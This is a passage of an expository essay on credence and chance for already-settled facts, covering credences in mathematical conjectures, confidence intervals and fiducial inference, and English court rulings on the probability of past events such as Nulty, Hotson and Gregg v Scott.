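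Another condition on the list, which Gaifman proposed in 1964, concerns generalizations such as Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The condition is that someone who keeps checking cases of a generalization, and finds that every one holds, should approach certainty in it. A logical inductor doesn't satisfy this condition, and no computable method can do so while also becoming fully consistent in the limit. If a generalization is true but the theorem-prover can never derive it, a logical inductor's credence in it stays below 1 forever. This is a defect if enough examples should eventually convince us, but a virtue if only proof should bring certainty in mathematics.

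### Credences in conjectures

Famous conjectures are harder to assign probabilities to than the quadrillionth digit of pi because, unlike the digit, they don't belong to an obvious series of similar cases. P versus NP, which was still open in early December 2026, is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Someone might have a credence of 0.95 that the answer is no, but it is unclear which past questions should count as similar, or what share of those had the answer no. As with rain in Paris, the evidence may not support an exact number.

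Credences in conjectures can still respond to evidence in a disciplined way. According to the twin prime conjecture, infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs differ by less than 70 million. Garrabrant and colleagues recall being tempted to raise their credence in the conjecture, and ask by how much. Suppose someone had a credence of 0.90 in the conjecture and 0.96 in Zhang's weaker claim. The conjecture entails the weaker claim, so conditionalizing on it gives:

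0.90 / 0.96 = 0.9375.

Someone already almost sure of the weaker claim would have learned almost nothing from its truth, although the method of the proof might have encouraged them. The same calculation applies to later advances. Mackenzie's *A human set a new mathematical record. Then AI came for it* (September 2026) reported on a new record and a controversy over OpenAI's work, again in connection with twin primes.

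The calculation doesn't show where the 0.90 and 0.96 came from. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) presents a related model of fair bets on unproven statements and connects it with a proposal by the mathematician Doron Zeilberger, who expected mathematicians to start publishing "semi-rigorous" results, presented as almost certainly true when a full proof would cost too much. MacFie argues that such results would be partly subjective. That seems a fair warning about conjectures in general but a weaker one about pi, because even people with very different opinions would find it hard to ignore trillions of computed digits.

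The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of primes, was an open problem until November 2026. According to the hypothesis, a certain infinite set of solutions to an equation all lie on one line. By the 2020s, computers had checked more than ten trillion of these solutions and found every one on the line. This was strong evidence, but mathematicians knew that such evidence could mislead. For every number small enough to check by direct counting, there are fewer primes up to that number than a standard formula estimates. Yet J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that the estimate switches between too high and too low infinitely many times.

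Understanding AI, in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), reported that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on November 20, 2026, that he found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is written in Lean, which lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Since the hypothesis turned out to be provable, the probability axioms had required a credence of 1 in it all along. But a mathematician who had a credence of 0.95 in 2020 was not irrational, because nobody had a proof then. A colleague who was already certain was luckier but no more rational, like a gambler who is sure, correctly, that the die under a cup shows a six.

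Even before the proof, a person's credence in the hypothesis constrained their credence in its known consequences. Mathematicians had derived many results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then so is X." Anyone who knew such a derivation and had a credence of 0.95 in the hypothesis needed a credence of at least 0.95 in X. Someone who hadn't heard of the derivation could reasonably have had a lower credence in X. Anyone who knows both the derivation and the proof can now be certain of X.

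### Whether a mathematical statement can have a chance

The accounts of chance that disagree about the covered die seem to agree that the digit of pi has no chance strictly between 0 and 1 of being a seven. Lewis treated a proposition as a set of possible worlds, and a mathematical truth holds in all of them, so its chance is always 1. Eagle holds that an outcome has some chance of happening only if it can happen, and a digit that isn't a seven never could have been one. Hoefer thinks a die keeps its chance of 1/6 after the roll because someone rolled it, but nothing comparable happened to the digit.

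On Loewer's view, chances come from the best short summary of what happens, so they can exist even if determinism is true. "The digits are independent, and each value has a probability of 1/10" is short and fits the known digits of pi well, but a program of a few lines is a better summary because it produces every digit exactly. Adding probabilities to the program would make it no more informative. For coin tosses, replacing the probability would require the exact state of the early universe, which would take far too long to write down.

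The view that chances are relative to available evidence has a different problem, because the digit, unlike the order of a shuffled deck, follows from a definition that is available to everyone. Handfield and Wilson, who hold this view, would have to exclude facts that take too much computation to derive, and would also need a theory of chance that gives a value based on the remaining evidence.

Chance does enter if someone chooses the position at random. Suppose a machine picks one of the first million positions, each with the same chance. Since 99,800 of those digits are sevens, the chance that it picks a seven is 0.0998. This chance comes from the machine's random choice, so once it has picked a position, the statement that the digit in that numbered position is a seven has no such chance.

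Chances might also be evidence about mathematics. Hoek (2020), in *Chance and the Continuum Hypothesis*, uses them to argue against a famous conjecture about infinite sets. According to the continuum hypothesis, no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of points on a line. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute it. Hoek considers a spinning pointer that can stop at any angle, and makes four assumptions about it:

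1. The pointer stops at exactly one angle.
2. No single angle has a positive chance.
3. Every set of angles, however complicated, has some chance of containing the result.
4. If several sets don't overlap, the chance that the result is in one of them is the sum of their chances, even for an endless list of sets.

Stanisław Ulam proved in 1930 that chances can't satisfy all four conditions if the number of angles is the smallest infinity above that of the whole numbers. If the assumptions are true, the number of angles must be larger than that, and the continuum hypothesis is false. Hoek acknowledges that the third assumption is the most contentious. Mathematicians usually assign chances only to a restricted class of "measurable" sets, a restriction he regards as a convenience rather than a fact about the world. He also grants that someone could reject the second assumption by holding that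 determinism is necessarily true and rules out chances other than 0 and 1.

In this argument the pointer has chances and the continuum hypothesis does not, but opinions about the pointer can still affect a credence in the hypothesis. Someone who is certain of the standard axioms, knows Ulam's theorem and has a credence of 0.6 that all four assumptions are true should have a credence of at most 0.4 in the continuum hypothesis.

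## A confidence interval after the data are in

Paul weighs one of his dice on a cheap scale, which reads 8 grams. The scale's errors are normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 gram. The die's weight is already settled, like the face under the cup, but Paul doesn't know what it is. A statistician would report a 95% confidence interval from 6.04 to 9.96 grams.

In 95% of weighings, the scale's error is less than 1.96 grams in either direction, so the true weight is within 1.96 grams of the reading. If Paul always takes the interval from 1.96 grams below the reading to 1.96 grams above it, his intervals will vary from one weighing to the next, but 95% of them will contain the die's fixed weight. This long-run proportion is the procedure's coverage. It is the same for a light die as for a heavy one, so Paul needs no prior opinion about the weight.

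Jerzy Neyman set out the theory of such intervals in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* (1937). He told the practical statistician to make the observations, calculate the two limits, and state that the true value lies between them. Someone who always does this with 99% intervals will be right about 99% of the time, even if every problem concerns a different quantity.

### Neyman's refusal

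Neyman then supposed that a calculation had given limits of 1 and 2, and asked whether the probability that the true value lies between them is still 99%. "The answer is obviously in the negative," he wrote. The value is an unknown constant, so the probability is 1 if it lies between those limits and 0 if it doesn't. He said the same of the thousandth digit of pi and of the average income of Londoners in 1935. He also thought such probabilities useless, because anyone who knew whether the probability was 1 or 0 could state the fact instead.

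This is the 0-or-1 argument about the covered die, applied to a weight instead of a face. It follows from Neyman's definition of probability as the share of possible results in a set that have some property. He relied on long-run frequencies to connect that share with real experiments. If the set has only one member, the share is 0 or 1, like the frequency of sixes in a series of one roll. Von Mises would have given the single case no probability. Neyman did give it one, but nobody could use it without knowing whether it was 0 or 1.

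Neyman did not think his definition was the only legitimate one. He contrasted it with Harold Jeffreys's theory, in which a statement about London incomes could have any probability from 0 to 1, depending on economic knowledge. Neyman's "no" is therefore about frequencies and leaves open how confident Paul should be.

### Pricing a ticket on the interval

Neyman's third step is to state that the die's weight is between 6.04 and 9.96 grams. He later explained that this statement expresses no belief, and that we merely decide "to behave as if we actually knew" (quoted in Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015, *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*). Someone who knew the weight was in that range would pay up to $1 for a ticket that pays $1 if it is. A person who paid $1 for such a ticket on every 95% interval would lose an average of 5 cents a ticket.

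In *Confidence as Forecast*, Scott Lee (2026) scores Neyman's statement as a forecast with a probability of 1. Under the Brier score, its average penalty for 95% intervals is 0.05, compared with 0.0475 for a forecast of 0.95. For 50% intervals, its penalty is 0.5, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5. Neyman could reply that he never offered a forecast, but then Paul can't use Neyman's rule to price the ticket.

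Lee also describes a version of the Monty Hall game in which each cup hides a range of dollar amounts and one range contains a secret sum. He argues that a player who follows Neyman would declare that the range under the cup picked first contains the sum, refuse to switch, and win one game in three instead of two in three. This seems unfair to Neyman, who chose procedures by how often they are right. Switching before declaring is right twice as often as staying, so Neyman could recommend it too.

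A companion paper has a better example. Scott Lee (2026), in *Either a Confidence Interval Covers, or It Doesn't (Or Does It?)*, imagines a patient who tests positive for flu. The test detects 75% of cases and gives a false positive for 2% of people without flu, and 10% of such patients have it. The probability that she has flu is:

(0.75 × 0.10) / (0.75 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90) = 0.81.

The patient already has flu or doesn't, but her doctor would be foolish to ignore the 81%. According to Lee, people get a probability of 0 or 1 by conditioning on the hidden fact itself, when they should condition only on the information they have.

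That is also the right advice about the covered die. But the doctor's calculation uses how common flu is. If only 1% of such patients had flu, the same positive test would give a probability of 27%. The calculation of Paul's confidence interval doesn't use how common different weights are, so the flu example doesn't show that his credence should be 0.95.

### Two draws from a uniform distribution

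A simple case shows how far coverage and rational credence can differ. Someone draws two numbers at random from a uniform distribution that extends 0.5 on either side of a value you don't know. Your interval runs from the lower number to the higher one.

The interval misses the value only if both draws fall on the same side of it. Both fall below it with probability 1/4 and both above it with probability 1/4, so the coverage is 50%. But two draws on the same side of the value can't be more than 0.5 apart. If yours are 0.7 apart, the interval certainly contains the value, and a credence of 0.5 would be a mistake.

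Now suppose the draws are a smaller distance d apart. The value must be within 0.5 of both, which leaves a range of possibilities of length 1 − d. If you had a flat prior, meaning that you considered all values equally likely beforehand, you should now spread your credence evenly over this range. Your interval takes up a length d of it, so:

credence that the interval contains the value = d / (1 − d).

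When d is 0.1, this is 0.1/0.9, or 1/9.

The result doesn't depend on the flat prior. Whatever the value is, when two draws are 0.1 apart, the lower one is equally likely to fall anywhere in a stretch of length 0.9. The interval contains the value only if the lower draw falls in a particular part of that stretch, which has length 0.1. So 1/9 is also the long-run frequency with which intervals of this width contain the value, and Neyman accepted frequencies of this kind. The expected results for 10,000 pairs of draws are as follows.

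| Distance between the draws | Pairs | Intervals containing the value | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less than 0.1 | 1,900 | 100 | 5% |
| 0.1 to 0.25 | 2,475 | 525 | 21% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 3,125 | 1,875 | 60% |
| More than 0.5 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 100% |
| All pairs | 10,000 | 5,000 | 50% |

Morey and colleagues make the same point with a lost submarine. It is 10 meters long, with a rescue hatch in the middle, and it releases two bubbles from random points along its length. The rescuers see bubbles half a meter apart, so the hatch could be anywhere within a 9.5-meter range. Their statisticians offer several intervals, all centered on the same point and all from procedures with 50% coverage. The interval between the bubbles is 0.5 meters long, one based on the bubbles' average position is 2.93 meters long, and a Bayesian one is 4.75 meters long. When bubbles are this far apart, these intervals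 contain the hatch about 5%, 31% and 50% of the time, respectively.

If the rescuers had a credence of 0.5 in each interval, they would have to be certain that the hatch was not in the 4.25 meters covered by the longest interval but not by the shortest. They have no reason to rule out that stretch. Neyman's theory gives them no grounds for rejecting the shortest interval. He preferred procedures that exclude false values as often as possible, and the best procedure by that standard gives exactly this half-meter interval here.

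### When coverage can guide credence

Someone who knows only that the procedure has 50% coverage, and hasn't seen the draws, should have a credence of 0.5 that the interval contains the value. Seeing the distance between the draws changes this, because the distance is evidence about whether this particular interval contains the value. It is evidence without changing anyone's opinion about the coverage, so it resembles inadmissible evidence under the Principal Principle. Coverage can guide a person's credence only if they know nothing that distinguishes their interval from the others.

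Morey and colleagues use the name "Fundamental Confidence Fallacy" for inferring from 95% coverage that one can be 95% certain an observed interval contains the true value. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, reports that this reading is common even among experienced researchers. But some of these researchers may be reasoning better than the word "fallacy" suggests. In a statement that Morey and colleagues criticize, Masson and Loftus give the interval a 95% probability "in the absence of any other information." The distance between the bubbles is other information, so the submarine example doesn't refute that statement. It does show that such information can be in the data themselves, and that a researcher who reports only the two limits may overlook it.

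Morey and colleagues find the same problem in a published method for estimating how much of the variation in an experiment comes from differences between groups. For one set of results from three groups of ten people, the method gives a 68% confidence interval from 0 to 0.01. If the groups were slightly more similar, the interval would be empty, and nobody should have a credence of 0.68 that an empty interval contains the true value.

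Background knowledge can also make a particular interval more or less likely than 95% to contain the true value, even when the reading itself gives no sign of whether the error was large. Suppose Paul took the die from a mixed bag in which weights follow a bell curve with an average of 5 grams and a standard deviation of 1 gram. If the scale reads 8 grams, the die is likely to be fairly heavy and the reading is likely to be too high. Among dice from the bag that read 8 grams, the true weights average 6.5 grams, and only 74% are between 6.04 and 9.96. If Paul knows about the bag, his credence that the interval contains the true weight should therefore be 0.74. For dice that read 5 grams, the interval contains the true weight 99.4% of the time, and coverage across all readings is still 95%.

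### Fisher's fiducial argument

Ronald Fisher wanted a probability for the unknown value without a prior, and in 1930 he proposed what he called the fiducial argument. Applied to Paul's scale, it has three steps:

1. The reading minus the true weight follows a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 gram, whatever the true weight is.
2. After the scale reads 8, keep the same distribution for the difference.
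3. The true weight is 8 minus that difference, so it has a bell-curve distribution centered on 8, and the probability that it is between 6.04 and 9.96 is 95%.

The second step is like keeping a credence of 1/6 after the die lands. It is reasonable if the number 8 is no evidence about the size of the error, as when Paul has no idea what dice weigh, but not if he knows about the bag. Fisher therefore seems to need an assumption about Paul's prior knowledge after all. *Resolving the Induction Problem* (Youngjo Lee, 2020) reports that Savage described Fisher's project as an attempt to make "the Bayesian omelet without breaking the Bayesian egg".

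Zabell (1992) writes in *R. A. Fisher and Fiducial Argument* that Fisher's argument was at first almost indistinguishable from Neyman's. Fisher later tried to justify applying the procedure's frequency to a single case by requiring that nobody can recognize a subset of cases, such as close pairs of draws, in which the frequency is different. Zabell reports that the crucial argument relied on an intuition that Buehler and Feddersen proved false in 1963. Their work concerned the t interval, the textbook interval for an average when the spread of the data is also unknown. Morey and colleagues note that wider t intervals contain the true value more often than narrower ones.

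Statisticians still disagree about how much of the fiducial argument is sound. Hampel (2003), in *The proper fiducial argument*, defends its earliest form as the first attempt to connect probabilities of random events with probabilities that express knowledge. Dawid (2020), in *Fiducial inference then and now*, finds the argument unambiguous and consistent only under very limited conditions.

### What a Bayesian needs

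A Bayesian uses Bayes' theorem to combine a prior distribution for the unknown value with the data. The resulting posterior distribution gives a credence for any interval, including Paul's 0.74. Morey and colleagues recommend intervals based on the posterior, because a person with that prior should have a credence of 0.95 that the value lies in an interval with a 95% posterior probability.

Neyman objected that most unknown quantities are constants, which have no prior distribution in his sense, and that when a quantity does have one, it is rarely known. The first objection doesn't affect credences, since Paul can be uncertain about a constant. The second is harder to answer. If Paul knows nothing about the die, a flat prior over its weight and a flat prior over the logarithm of its weight give different posteriors, the same problem that arose for the die's edge and volume.

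A mistaken prior can also make Bayesian intervals unreliable. Suppose Paul uses the bag's distribution, but somebody has slipped in a metal die that weighs 9 grams. If he weighed it many times and calculated a Bayesian 95% interval from each reading alone, only about 11% of these intervals would contain its weight. His confidence intervals would still contain it 95% of the time. A laboratory therefore has good reason to care about coverage, even though coverage does not determine what Paul should believe about one interval.

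### Confidence as a betting rate

In *Epistemic confidence, the Dutch Book and relevant subsets*, Pawitan, Lee and Lee (2021) ask when the confidence level can serve as a betting price without a prior. They imagine a market of intelligent traders who all know the data and the statistical model. They call a confidence level "epistemic" if an outsider who also trades in the market cannot make a risk-free profit from someone who bets at that price.

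Suppose your two draws are 0.1 apart, and you consider 50 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the interval contains the value. The other traders take the distance into account, so the market price is 11 cents. An outsider can buy a ticket at that price, sell it to you for 50 cents, and gain 39 cents whether or not the interval contains the value. Without the market, nobody could guarantee a gain from a single bet with you, since your prices of 50 cents for "yes" and 50 cents for "no" are consistent with each other, but you would lose on average over many bets.

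The outsider's profit depends on what Pawitan and colleagues call a relevant subset, a recognizable group of cases in which coverage is higher than the stated level, or lower, by at least some fixed amount whatever the true value is. They prove that, under certain mathematical conditions, no such subset exists if the interval uses all the information in the data about the unknown value. The interval from the single reading on Paul's scale meets this requirement. The interval from the two draws meets it only if you calculate coverage among pairs the same distance apart, which again gives d/(1 − d).

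These results state more exactly when the data give no reason to single out an interval. But the traders know only the data and the model. If they also knew about Paul's bag of dice, they would price the ticket on his interval at 74 cents, and his price of 95 cents would no longer be safe. The argument also assumes that traders without such knowledge would settle on the coverage as their price, which is close to what it is supposed to show. Pawitan and colleagues acknowledge that there can be more than one suitable way to group the possible samples, and the coverage may then depend on which grouping is chosen.

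It is also unclear whether confidence is a kind of credence. Pawitan and Lee, in *Confidence as Likelihood*, classify it as an "extended likelihood", a measure that also applies to unobserved events. *Comments on Confidence as Likelihood by Pawitan and Lee in Statistical Science* replies that they use the wrong extended likelihood. Youngjo Lee (2025), in *Epistemic Confidence Statement via Extended Likelihood*, agrees with Neyman that a statement about an observed interval can't be a probability statement, because the parameter's value and the interval's limits are both fixed. He instead gives the interval a "confidence" of 95%, which he says doesn't obey Bayes' theorem.

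Lee's treatment of sunrises shows how different confidence and credence can be. If the sun has risen on every day observed, even for only ten days, his method gives complete confidence that it will always rise. But if the sun rose on only 99% of days in the long run, there would still be a 90% chance of ten sunrises in a row, and the method would then give complete confidence in something false. Anyone who used that confidence as a credence would bet everything they owned that the sun will always rise. The theorem about betting prices doesn't justify this bet, because it covers continuous measurements rather than counts. Lee says that expected utility, the usual basis for deciding which bets to accept, can't be calculated from confidence.

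## English courts on the probability of a past event

Neyman would give any claim about a fixed weight a probability of either 0 or 1. In 2013 an English appeal court took a similar position on the cause of a fire, even though English judges in civil cases have to decide which account of the past is more probable.

### The fire at the recycling center

On April 2, 2005, a fire broke out at a recycling center near Milton Keynes. Michael Nulty, a self-employed electrical engineer, had been working there alone. The council that owned the center sued him, saying he had dropped a cigarette end. He denied smoking in the building and died before the trial. His insurer blamed either an intruder or sparks from a disused cable that someone had left live.

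The trial judge ruled out an intruder. He thought the cable was a remote possibility, because it required a chain of unlikely events. For example, a rat might have gnawed through tough insulation, and someone would then have had to move the cable so that bare wire touched metal while the power was off. The cigarette also seemed unlikely when considered by itself, since Nulty was an experienced electrician and former part-time fireman who knew that waste paper covered the floor. But the judge held that if the other causes were very much less likely, the cigarette became "in law" the probable cause.

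The insurer appealed. In *Nulty & Ors v Milton Keynes Borough Council* (2013), Lord Justice Toulson held in the Court of Appeal that no rule of law requires a judge who has eliminated the alternatives to accept the remaining explanation. The judge must still ask whether it is more likely than not to be true. The council's lawyer had argued that the balance of probability, the standard of proof in civil cases, means a probability above 50%, so a court with a closed list of possible causes should assign each one a figure and see whether any exceeds 50%. Toulson called this "intrinsically unsound". He wrote that percentages may suit future events, but that it is "illusory" to express the probability of a past event this way. Nobody can properly speak of "a 25 per cent chance that something has happened", he reasoned, because "Either it has or it has not."

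The council won anyway. Toulson thought the cable theory required a remarkable combination of events, whereas the only objection to the cigarette theory was that one would not have expected Nulty to behave that way. So the court compared how likely the two past events were, but refused to give either a numerical probability.

The statistician David Spiegelhalter responded in Understanding Uncertainty's *Court of Appeal bans Bayesian probability (and Sherlock Holmes)*. Prince William and his wife were expecting a baby, whose sex was already settled. Spiegelhalter wrote that, by the court's reasoning, nobody in a courtroom could reasonably discuss the probability that it was a girl. He suspected that the word "chance" was part of the problem. If Toulson's remark means, as Lewis and Eagle hold, that past events have no chances strictly between 0 and 1, it is defensible, but it does not follow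 that a judge's credence in a past event must be 0 or 1.

Norman Fenton, who wrote *"No such thing as probability" in the Law?*, had heard the same argument from an eminent lawyer, who said a man is "100% guilty" if he did it and "0% guilty" if he didn't. Fenton complained that the court was banning the whole reason for presenting evidence, which is to help people work out how probable it is that the defendant did it. His complaint goes too far, because Toulson still wanted judges to weigh the evidence and decide what was more likely.

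A commenter on Spiegelhalter's post defended the court, arguing that Toulson meant only that once a court decides a past event probably happened, it treats the event as certain. English law does have that rule, but it applies after the court has decided, so it doesn't follow that there was no probability to consider beforehand.

### Improbable causes and the Popi M

Toulson relied on an earlier case about the Popi M, a ship that sank in calm seas after water rushed in through a hole in its side. The owners could claim on their insurance if a "peril of the sea" had sunk the ship, and they suggested that it had hit a submarine. The insurers blamed wear and tear. The trial judge rejected the insurers' account of how wear and tear had made the hole, and accepted the submarine explanation despite its "inherent improbability".

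In *Rhesa Shipping Company S.A. v Edmunds (Popi M)* (1985), the House of Lords reversed the judge's decision. Lord Brandon compared the judge's reasoning to Sherlock Holmes's maxim that once every impossible explanation is gone, the one left over has to be true, even if it is very unlikely. He had three objections. First, a judge does not have to decide what happened, and can find instead that the party with the burden of proof has not proved its case. Second, the maxim works only when all the relevant facts are known, and the wreck lay too deep for a diver to examine the hole. Third, it is against common sense to call an event extremely improbable and then find that it probably happened.

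The last objection depends on whether the event is improbable before or after we know there was a fire. Suppose that in a million afternoons like Nulty's, a cigarette would start a fire on ten and a cable on one. Either kind of fire is extremely improbable beforehand. But once we know there was a fire, only those 11 afternoons matter. The probability that a cigarette caused it is then 10/11, or about 91%, so a judge can accept that explanation without offending common sense.

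Suppose that causes nobody has thought of would start fires on another 12 of the million afternoons. The probability that a cigarette started the fire falls to 10/23, or 43%. A cigarette is still ten times as likely as the cable, but the council has not proved its case. This supports Lord Brandon's second objection. Fenton had a similar concern about the assumption that Nulty's fire had only three possible causes. In the Popi M case, the trial judge acknowledged that wear and tear might have made the hole in some way that nobody had identified.

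### The boy who fell from a tree

Toulson cited Hotson v East Berkshire Health Authority, which the House of Lords decided in 1987, for his remark about a 25% chance. A 13-year-old boy had fallen 12 feet from a tree and broken his hip. The hospital failed to diagnose the fracture for five days, and loss of blood permanently damaged the joint. The trial judge found a 75% chance that the fall had ruptured so many blood vessels that the damage was inevitable. That left a 25% chance that prompt treatment would have saved the joint. The judge awarded the boy £11,500, according to E-lawresources' *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority*, and the Court of Appeal agreed that the boy should receive damages for the lost 25% chance.

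The House of Lords unanimously disagreed. Whether enough blood vessels had survived the fall was a question of past fact, and on the balance of probability they had not. The boy's fate was therefore already fixed when he reached the hospital, so the delay had caused him no loss that the law would compensate.

A digest of the case, *Hotson v East Berkshire Health Authority*, explains that the law treated the 75% finding as a finding that the damage would actually have occurred. The Lords needed that figure, or at least a judgment that it was above half, to decide against the claimant. They refused to make the hospital pay in proportion to the remaining 25%, but this does not show that a 25% probability of a past event is meaningless.

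In the House of Lords case *Gregg v. Scott* (2005), Lord Nicholls explained the general rule that courts decide past facts on the balance of probability and make no deduction for doubt. He quoted Lord Diplock on how a court treats such facts: "Anything that is more probable than not it treats as certain." Courts value future possibilities by their likelihood instead. *McGregor on Damages* (2009) explains the *Hotson* decision by the same rule.

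Suppose a worker says an accident at work injured his hand. Damages for the injury would be £10,000, and he has a 20% chance of later developing arthritis from it, which would add another £20,000. If the court thinks it 51% likely that the accident caused the injury, he gets the full £10,000 plus 20% of £20,000, a total of £14,000. If the court thinks it 49% likely, he gets nothing.

The rule can be defended as a way to limit mistakes. The boy's £11,500 was a quarter of £46,000. If 100 boys had the same evidence and each had an injury worth £46,000, the delay would have caused the damage in 25 cases. Paying every boy £11,500 would cost the hospital £1.15 million, which is the value of the harm it caused. But 75 boys would get £11,500 too much and 25 would get £34,500 too little, so the errors would add up to £1.725 million. If the hospital paid nobody, 75 boys would get the right amount and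 25 would get £46,000 too little, for a total error of £1.15 million.

The all-or-nothing rule does better here because the calculation uses the absolute difference between each payment and the correct one. Proportional payment does better if we square those differences, as the Brier score does. The court has to start from the 25% with either measure.

### Gregg v Scott

Malcolm Gregg's doctor told him that a lump under his arm was harmless, but it was cancer. The mistake delayed his treatment by nine months. According to the statistics, 42% of patients like him would survive for ten years if treated promptly, compared with 25% after the delay. Since 42% is less than half, the trial judge held that Gregg would probably not have been cured even with prompt treatment. The House of Lords dismissed his appeal by three votes to two.

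Lord Hoffmann, in the majority, said that the law regards the world as "in principle bound by laws of causality". The progress of Gregg's disease had a determinate cause, even if medicine could not identify it. "What we lack is knowledge," he wrote, and the law deals with that lack through the burden of proof. He made an exception for human actions, because the law treats people as having free will.

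However, if everything except human choice has a determinate cause, whether the worker's hand will become arthritic may be as fixed as whether the accident injured it. Determinate causes therefore can't explain why courts use percentages for the first question and not the second. Lord Hoffmann's other explanation was that courts use percentages to measure a loss once the claimant has proved that the defendant caused it, and Gregg had not proved this. He added that a general right to damages for lost chances would have enormous consequences for insurers and the National Health Service, so Parliament should decide whether to create one. These reasons for not paying Gregg are compatible with a credence of 42% that he would have survived with prompt treatment.

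Lord Nicholls, dissenting, thought the rule produced "rough justice". A patient whose prospects fell from 60% to 40% could get damages, while one whose prospects fell from 40% to nothing could not. According to the statistics, delaying treatment in 100 cases like Gregg's would lead to about 17 more deaths within ten years, but none of the 100 patients could recover damages for the lost prospect of survival.

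He also distinguished Gregg's case from the boy's. Someone who knew the condition of the boy's blood vessels after the fall would have known whether prompt treatment could save the joint, but nobody could have learned enough about Gregg's cancer to say how he would have responded to earlier treatment. Lord Hoffmann saw no principle in this distinction. He pointed out that part of the reason the boy could not prove his case was that the hospital had negligently failed to examine him.

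Lord Hope, the other dissenter, emphasized that the tumor had spread during the delay. Gregg had proved this physical injury on the balance of probability, and Lord Hope thought it entitled him to damages for its consequences.

Even Lord Nicholls wanted to keep the general distinction between past and future. He acknowledged that a past event can be as uncertain as a future one, but thought the distinction worked well enough in most cases.

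### How deciding in stages can go wrong

Lord Hoffmann restated the rule about past facts in Re B, a 2008 child-protection case. He described the law as a "binary system" whose only values are 0 and 1. If a party proves a fact, the court gives it a value of 1 and treats it as having happened. Otherwise the value is 0. Paul wanted the same numbers for the covered die, but the court assigns them by a legal rule after weighing the evidence, and they do not measure how strong that evidence was.

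This can cause trouble when a court has to decide several facts in turn. In *D (a Child), Re* (2014), usually called Re D, Mr Justice Mostyn in the High Court had to decide whether a mother had deliberately turned off her seriously ill baby's oxygen. Everyone agreed there were three possibilities: the oxygen was never off and a nurse was mistaken, a student nurse had turned it off by accident, or the mother had turned it off.

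The local authority's lawyer asked him to decide first whether the supply had been off. He thought this only just more likely than not, and used 55% as an example. If he then treated it as certain, he would only have to choose between the student nurse and the mother. Again as an example, he supposed that the student nurse was 60% likely to be responsible if the supply had been off, and the mother 40%. The overall credences are then:

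Student nurse: 0.55 × 0.60 = 0.33

Mother: 0.55 × 0.40 = 0.22.

| Possibility | Overall credence | Result of deciding in stages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The supply was never off | 45% | Rejected at the first stage |
| The student nurse turned it off | 33% | Found as a fact |
| The mother turned it off | 22% | Rejected at the second stage |

The court would find that the student nurse had done it, even though its own credences made it 67% likely that she had not. If the 60% and 40% were swapped, it would find that the mother had tried to kill her child, on a credence of only 33%. More stages can make the problem worse. If each of three findings is 55% likely given the ones before it, the probability that all three are true is only about 17%.

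Mostyn therefore argued that judges should consider the possibilities "in parallel, rather than in series". He found that the supply had been off, but was not satisfied that either woman had turned it off. Yet the parties had agreed that if it was off, one of the two women must have turned it off. If the court gave the first finding a value of 1 and each accusation a value of 0, its findings would contradict each other. Similarly, each face of the covered die has a credence of 1/6, so a court that considered the faces one at a time would find that none of them is showing.

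Mostyn and the statistician Ian Hunt returned to the case in *Probability reasoning in judicial fact-finding* (Hunt and Mostyn, 2019). They argue that a court should apply the binary rule only to the final question. In Re D, that question was whether the mother had turned off the oxygen, so the court did not need to treat it as certain that someone had turned it off.

### "Pseudo-mathematical" reasoning

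In another case, Re L (2017), Mr Justice Francis had to decide how a ten-year-old girl had died from pressure on her neck. He put the probability of suicide at about 10%, and the probabilities of an accident and of a deliberate act by someone else at about 45% each. He added the figures for suicide and accident to get 55%, and concluded that the local authority had not proved a deliberate act by someone else.

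In *A (Children)* (2018), known as Re A, the Court of Appeal overturned Francis's decision and ordered a new trial. Lady Justice King, citing Toulson, rejected both the percentages and the addition, and called the approach "pseudo-mathematical". She also held that Francis had failed to consider the evidence as a whole. He had given no weight to the girl's other injuries, which the medical experts thought made a deliberate act more likely.

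This second criticism is sound whether or not a judge uses numbers, since a credence should fit all the evidence. Suppose a judge has a credence of 45% in one explanation, then considers a further piece of evidence that is three times as probable under that explanation as under its rivals. The credence should rise to:

(0.45 × 3) / (0.45 × 3 + 0.55) = 0.71.

So omitting evidence can change the result of a case, but it is a different mistake from using percentages.

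The objection to adding the probabilities of rival explanations is harder to defend. King's own test is whether the case for believing that something happened is more compelling than the case for not reaching that belief. Accident and suicide are both reasons not to believe that someone killed the girl, so a judge who applies this test has to consider them together. A judge who compared a deliberate act with each of them separately could accept an explanation with a credence of 40% over rivals with 35% and 25%.

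Hunt and Mostyn answer the charge of pseudo-mathematics with the examples of a covered coin and a covered die, for which they give probabilities of 0.5 and one in six. They admit to "an element of vindicatorship", since Mostyn was defending his own reasoning. Their examples refute the claim that a percentage makes no sense for a past event. But a fair die has a known chance of landing on each face, whereas a judge may have no comparable basis for assigning a probability to a fire or a death.

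### The case against using numbers

Francis warned that nobody should regard his figures as accurate, yet his explanation of the result depended on them. If he had moved six percentage points from accident to a deliberate act, the latter would have reached 51% and the local authority would have won. Lady Hale had already called percentages "positively unhelpful" in Re B. Using them was less risky in Re D, where the mother's 22% would have had to more than double to change the outcome.

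Imprecise credences could let courts avoid false precision. If the evidence supports only a range from 30% to 60% for an explanation, the judge can find it unproved without choosing a number in between. This fits Toulson's view of the Popi M, that the evidence for the submarine was no stronger than "the case for remaining agnostic".

A probability above 50% may not be enough for proof. In a standard example that Hunt and Mostyn discuss, a bus hits Mrs. Brown, who is color-blind, on a street where 60% of the buses belong to the blue company and 40% to the red. Most people think she should not win a case against the blue company on that statistic alone. One proposed reason is that the statistic would be the same whichever company's bus had hit her, whereas a reliable witness who says the bus was blue would probably have said something different if it had been red.

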